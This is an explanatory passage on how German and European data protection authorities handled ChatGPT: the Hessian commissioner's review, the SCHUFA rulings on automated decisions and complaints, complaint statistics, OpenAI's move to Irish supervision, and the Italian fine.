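Taken literally, this was a strict standard in 2023. The authorities were still questioning OpenAI about these points, so a Hessian company could hardly have been sure of the answers. But Roßnagel did not tell organisations to avoid ChatGPT, and his own office used it for the chapter. The prompt he printed contained no personal data, so this use was far less risky than, for example, summarising a patient's file.

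An organisation that goes ahead should divide responsibilities appropriately in its contract with the provider and make sure that people can exercise their rights. It should also prevent the improper collection of users' data, explain the processing clearly and choose settings that protect privacy. According to Pesch, a company that merely uses a general model does not usually increase the risk that someone will extract the original training data, but if it trains the model further on its own files, it mainly needs to examine whether someone could extract those.

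The Data Protection Conference published more extensive guidance on AI and data protection (Orientierungshilfe) on 6 May 2024. In August 2024, the Hessian state government said it would take this guidance into account in model rules for the use of generative AI in the state administration.

### Human checks and the SCHUFA judgment

The HBDI also wanted people to check AI results in every case, as thoroughly as the risk required, so that they could correct false, inappropriate or legally questionable content. Article 22 of the GDPR prohibits decisions about people based solely on automated processing if the decisions have legal effects for them or affect them in a similarly serious way. A refusal of credit is a typical example. There are exceptions, such as when the person explicitly consents, but the company must then provide safeguards, including the right to human intervention.

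An organisation might try to avoid Article 22 by having an employee approve whatever the system recommends. The European Court of Justice made this harder on 7 December 2023 in case C-634/21, which the HBDI discusses in chapter 1.1. The case concerned SCHUFA, a German credit agency that scores how likely people are to repay their debts. SCHUFA supplied the score, and a bank decided on the loan. In proceedings involving Roßnagel, a court in Wiesbaden asked whether this arrangement came under Article 22.

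The Court's answer depended on whether the score played a decisive role ("maßgebliche Rolle") in the bank's decision. If it did, Article 22 can apply even though a person at the bank formally made the decision. The HBDI read the judgment as covering all decisions that an automated system prepares and a human then makes, and expected it to matter for many uses of AI. Whether the system's role is decisive depends on the circumstances of each case.

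Language models can play such a role in recruitment. Pesch notes that companies already use them to select applicants. If an employer asks a chatbot to rank 200 applications and a manager reads only the top ten, the ranking has in effect rejected the other 190. For the human check to count, the manager would need the time, information and authority to overrule the ranking, and would have to look at some of the rejected applications too.

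## Complaints, the state of the review and what followed

On 7 December 2023, the day of the scoring judgment, the European Court of Justice also decided two joined cases about SCHUFA, C-26/22 and C-64/22. They were mainly about how long the agency may store insolvency data, but the Court also settled what a data protection authority must do when someone complains. Under Article 77 of the GDPR, anyone who believes that a company is processing their data unlawfully can complain free of charge to a data protection authority, for example the one where they live or work. A Hessian resident would normally send a complaint about ChatGPT to Roßnagel.

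### What the authority owes a complainant

The two claimants had been through insolvency proceedings and obtained early release from their remaining debts. The public register deleted this information after six months, but SCHUFA kept it for three years, as its trade association's code of conduct allowed. Both complained to Roßnagel and later sued him in the administrative court in Wiesbaden, which referred the dispute to the European Court.

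Until then, lawyers had disagreed about whether a complaint was more than a petition, which entitles the sender to a reply but little else. The Court held that it is more. According to the HBDI's summary, the authority must conduct a normal administrative procedure, and its rejection of a complaint is a decision with legal effect that a court can review in full. Full review covers only how the authority established and assessed the facts. The authority keeps discretion over how it investigates and which measures it takes. A court can check its use of that discretion for errors but cannot substitute its own choice.

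Roßnagel was the defendant, so his emphasis on discretion is unsurprising. The Court soon confirmed that discretion in another case against him, C-768/21. It ruled on 26 September 2024 that an authority need not impose a fine or another corrective measure every time it finds a breach, according to the HBDI's report for 2024, *Dreiundfünfzigster Tätigkeitsbericht zum Datenschutz und Siebter Tätigkeitsbericht zur Informationsfreiheit* (2025).

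This division matters for Mia Müller, whom ChatGPT falsely accuses of lying in court. If Roßnagel rejected her complaint because he did not believe that the chatbot had produced the accusation, a judge could look at the evidence and disagree. If he accepted that OpenAI had broken the law but settled for a filter on the chatbot's answers, the judge could only review whether he had used his discretion properly. Her right to a court's review is therefore weakest on the choice of measure, which is often the hardest part of a case about a language model because developers can rarely remove one person's data from a trained model.

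A complainant must also be personally affected. The HBDI treats a message as a notice (Hinweis) rather than a complaint if it is anonymous or if the sender has only read an accusation against someone else. An authority can charge a fee for manifestly unfounded or excessive complaints, or refuse to act on them. Roßnagel criticises activists who deliberately provoke breaches and then complain under several pseudonyms. Someone who asks ChatGPT about themselves is hardly doing the same, but if they tried hundreds of prompts to obtain one error, the authority might put little effort into the case.

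Complaints can also lead to changes that help many other people. In 2024 Roßnagel dealt with many complaints about a company that used cameras and software to decide whether drivers were entitled to park. After the company repeatedly failed to explain clearly how its system worked, he announced that he intended to prohibit the processing because the company had not met its duty to demonstrate compliance. The company gave a full explanation only after this announcement, and by then the system no longer worked as the complainants had described. Roßnagel found the current version acceptable and dropped the planned prohibition, but opened proceedings over the company's poor cooperation.

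German authorities had also found OpenAI's first answers insufficient for a legal assessment, and responded with more questions. The parking case shows that Roßnagel could threaten a ban if questions were not enough, though a ban is easier to enforce against a company with property in Germany.

The Wiesbaden court received 17 new cases against Roßnagel in 2023. Most came from complainants who disagreed with his final assessment of their complaints, and five came from companies or other bodies challenging his orders. In 2024 the courts did not overturn or change any of his final decisions.

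### What the complaint figures show

The HBDI counted 3,520 complaints in 2023, compared with 3,738 in 2022. The number fell because the authority listed 593 notices separately for the first time, having previously counted such notices as complaints. Complaints and notices together rose about 10 percent, to 4,113.

The larger total of 7,162 written matters, up from 6,836 in 2022, consists of the complaints and notices, 1,115 written consultations and the data breach notifications. It is about twice the number of complaints.

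Chapter 16 has no category for AI or OpenAI. A complaint about ChatGPT would most naturally fall under electronic communication and the internet, where the authority recorded 289 complaints and 98 notices. The total of 387 was lower than the 436 complaints of 2022, so there was no visible surge in ChatGPT's first full year. But the authority might have recorded some complaints under other categories, such as employment if an employer had entered personnel records into ChatGPT, or schools if the complaint was about a teacher. The figures therefore don't show how many complaints, if any, concerned ChatGPT.

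Roßnagel does not describe any complaint about ChatGPT in Chapter 8.1 either. An authority can investigate on its own initiative, so the review does not imply that anyone in Hesse had complained.

The statistics are also a poor measure of the work the review involved. Roßnagel points out that large projects, such as assessing Microsoft 365, take up far more of his staff's time than one would expect from the case numbers. The same is probably true of two long questionnaires to OpenAI and the evaluation of its replies.

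The HBDI received 6,070 complaints in 2025, 58 percent more than the year before, according to its *Vierundfünfzigster Tätigkeitsbericht zum Datenschutz und Achter Tätigkeitsbericht zur Informationsfreiheit*.

| | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Complaints | 3,738 (including notices) | 3,520 | 3,839 | 6,070 |
| Data breach notifications | 1,754 | 1,934 | 2,141 | 2,730 |
| All written matters | 6,836 | 7,162 | 7,892 | 11,218 |
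| Fines | 113 | 124 | 47 | 47 |

Complaints about credit agencies rose from 503 to 1,613 in 2025, accounting for half of the overall increase in complaints, so the overall increase is weak evidence about AI. Because the number of staff stayed the same, it leaves the authority less time for its other work.

Few complaints end in a formal measure, because most companies correct a breach once the authority points it out. In 2023 Roßnagel issued 31 reprimands, 16 orders and 124 fines. The fines totalled 56,810 euros, an average of less than 460 euros each. A case against OpenAI would have been much larger.

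Roßnagel took the lead in four cross-border European cases in 2023 and declared himself concerned in only 13 of the 562 that his staff checked. The OpenAI review was probably not among the 562, because these checks are meant to identify a lead authority and OpenAI did not yet have one.

### The review at the end of 2023

Roßnagel concluded in one sentence of chapter 8.1 that the review was not complete at the end of the reporting period, but that some features had already emerged that required further critical questions. He did not name these features, and his conclusion was not a finding that OpenAI had broken the law. The features may have been subjects of the October questionnaire, such as sensitive data and the correction of errors, or something the authorities noticed afterwards.

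He also considered the possibility that OpenAI would open an establishment in the EU responsible for European users' data. He wrote that even then, the close cooperation the GDPR requires of European authorities would ensure that further action was consistent.

On 15 February 2024, less than seven weeks after the reporting period ended, OpenAI Ireland Limited became the controller for users in the European Economic Area and Switzerland. The one-stop shop then applied, and the Irish Data Protection Commission became the lead authority for OpenAI's cross-border processing.

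The EDPB's ChatGPT task force stated in its report of May 2024 that the national authorities would continue to investigate what OpenAI had done before 15 February. The Hessian review could therefore go on, but only as an examination of past conduct. To get OpenAI to change how ChatGPT handled data from then on, Roßnagel generally had to work through the Irish authority. Article 66 of the GDPR allows an authority to act alone in urgent cases, but only with measures that last no longer than three months.

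### One complaint before and after the move

Suppose Mia Müller lives in Kassel and complains to Roßnagel in October 2023. He is competent to handle the whole case. His staff can write to OpenAI in San Francisco, decide whether it has broken the law and order it to stop the chatbot from repeating the accusation. If he rejects the complaint, she can sue him in Wiesbaden. He would have difficulty enforcing an order, however, because OpenAI has no office in the EU.

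If she sends the same letter in March 2024, she can still address it to Roßnagel in German. His staff then enter the case in the authorities' shared information system, where the working language is English, and the Irish authority investigates. Because Roßnagel received the complaint, he counts as an authority concerned and has four weeks to object to the Irish draft decision.

If the Irish authority finds a breach and takes action, it addresses its decision to OpenAI Ireland, and Roßnagel informs Müller. If the authorities agree to reject the complaint, Article 60 requires Roßnagel to issue the rejection himself. This rule protects Müller, because she can then challenge the rejection in Wiesbaden and rely on the SCHUFA judgment. If the Irish authority upholds her complaint but chooses a measure she considers too weak, she would have to challenge that decision in Ireland.

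The move therefore put her opponent within reach of a European authority but made the procedure longer. Roßnagel could no longer decide the case alone. He had been in the same position when the Irish authority proposed not to fine Meta, and in that case the German objection succeeded.

### How consistent European action was

In its May 2024 report, the EDPB task force set out the national authorities' shared preliminary views. It left open whether legitimate interests could justify OpenAI's collection of training data from the internet, but suggested safeguards, such as excluding certain sources and deleting or anonymising personal data before training. It said that sensitive data being accessible online does not by itself mean that the person concerned has made them "manifestly public". It also said that OpenAI could not use its terms of service to make users responsible for complying with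 data protection law.

According to the task force, warning users that ChatGPT can produce false statements helps with transparency but does not satisfy the separate duty to keep personal data accurate. This supports a complaint like Müller's, because OpenAI could not answer it just by pointing to the warning below the chat window. The task force did not say what OpenAI would have to do instead, and its views did not bind any authority in an individual case.

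Later in 2024 the Irish authority, which is the lead authority for OpenAI, asked the EDPB for a common opinion on four legal questions about AI models. The HBDI reports that the board heard companies, researchers and other organisations on 4 November, while the German authorities debated successive drafts in the Data Protection Conference, and that Germany agreed to the text only after changes. The board adopted it as Opinion 28/2024 on 17 December. In this case, the cooperation that Roßnagel had expected produced a common position.

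Three days later the Italian authority announced a fine of 15 million euros against OpenAI, the result of the inquiry it had opened in March 2023. It found that OpenAI had trained ChatGPT on personal data without first identifying an adequate legal basis, had not informed people properly and had not notified the authority of the March 2023 data breach. OpenAI also lacked a system for verifying users' ages. The authority ordered a six-month information campaign in the Italian media and sent the file to the Irish authority to examine any ongoing violations.

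OpenAI appealed. A court in Rome suspended the fine in March 2025 and reportedly annulled it in March 2026. The Italian findings are therefore a weak guide to what a German authority would have decided, even though the two inquiries covered much the same processing.

Roßnagel's expectation concerned action after OpenAI had an EU establishment, so the fine does not quite contradict it. But the fine shows how far authorities could diverge over the earlier period, since the German authorities had published no joint assessment of OpenAI's answers in their reports for 2023.

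An Irish draft decision on ChatGPT, to which other authorities could object, would be a stronger test of the expectation. The HBDI gives two examples of cross-border cases with high fines in 2024, 290 million euros against Uber and 91 million against Meta, but mentions no decision against OpenAI there. By then, cooperation had produced shared legal principles for language models, which is less than handling an actual case consistently.

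### The Hessian reports for 2024 and 2025

Roßnagel returned to AI in chapter 8.1 of his report for 2024. In that chapter, he mentions ChatGPT only as an example of a popular chatbot, alongside Google's Gemini, and does not say what happened to the review or describe any complaint about OpenAI.

Roßnagel's legal view had become firmer, however. In 2023 he had seen good reasons to apply data protection law to language models. A year later the HBDI stated that models trained on personal data also contain personal data. Roßnagel regarded false answers as a sign that a model stores and reproduces data poorly, not as evidence that it stores none.

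On this view, Müller's rights extend to the model. Since developers still could not reliably correct or delete her data in the model, Roßnagel suggested considering other measures to compensate. Even a request for access can fail, because a developer no longer needs the training data after training and usually cannot reliably tell what the model learned about a person without it. A complaint to his authority in 2024 would therefore have had a clearer legal basis than one in 2023, but the technical remedies had hardly improved.

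Roßnagel also chaired the Data Protection Conference in 2024, when it set up a permanent working group on AI with lawyers and technical experts from all the German authorities. The AI task force that had prepared the questions to OpenAI was originally meant for individual topics.

The table of contents of the HBDI's report for 2025 lists a chapter on AI that covers the new working group, the use of AI in public administration and guidance on systems that look up documents before they answer. A separate chapter covers a review of DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company. No heading mentions OpenAI, but the headings alone don't show whether the ChatGPT review had ended, continued or passed to Ireland.

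### The Hessian parliament

In June 2024, four months after OpenAI's move to Ireland, Oliver Stirböck put nine questions to the Hessian state government, including how the European authorities and the Hessian commissioner divided responsibility for supervising OpenAI. The government answered the first question by explaining that it had no powers of review. It answered the other eight together, in a few sentences about how state employees and schools should use AI. It did not mention Ireland or assess OpenAI's replies.

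The activity report moved slowly through parliament. The Hessischer Landtag's *Beschlussempfehlung und Bericht* (2025) records that the Landtag's president referred it to the committee for digital affairs, innovation and data protection on 7 May 2024. The government's response, paper 21/1511, reached the committee on 2 January 2025. On 30 January the committee discussed both documents and recommended that the full parliament take note of the report and debate it.

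By then the account of the ChatGPT review was 13 months old, and OpenAI had been under Irish supervision for almost a year. A debate could still press Roßnagel to explain what had happened to the review, but because he is independent, parliament could not instruct him to finish it or reach a particular result.
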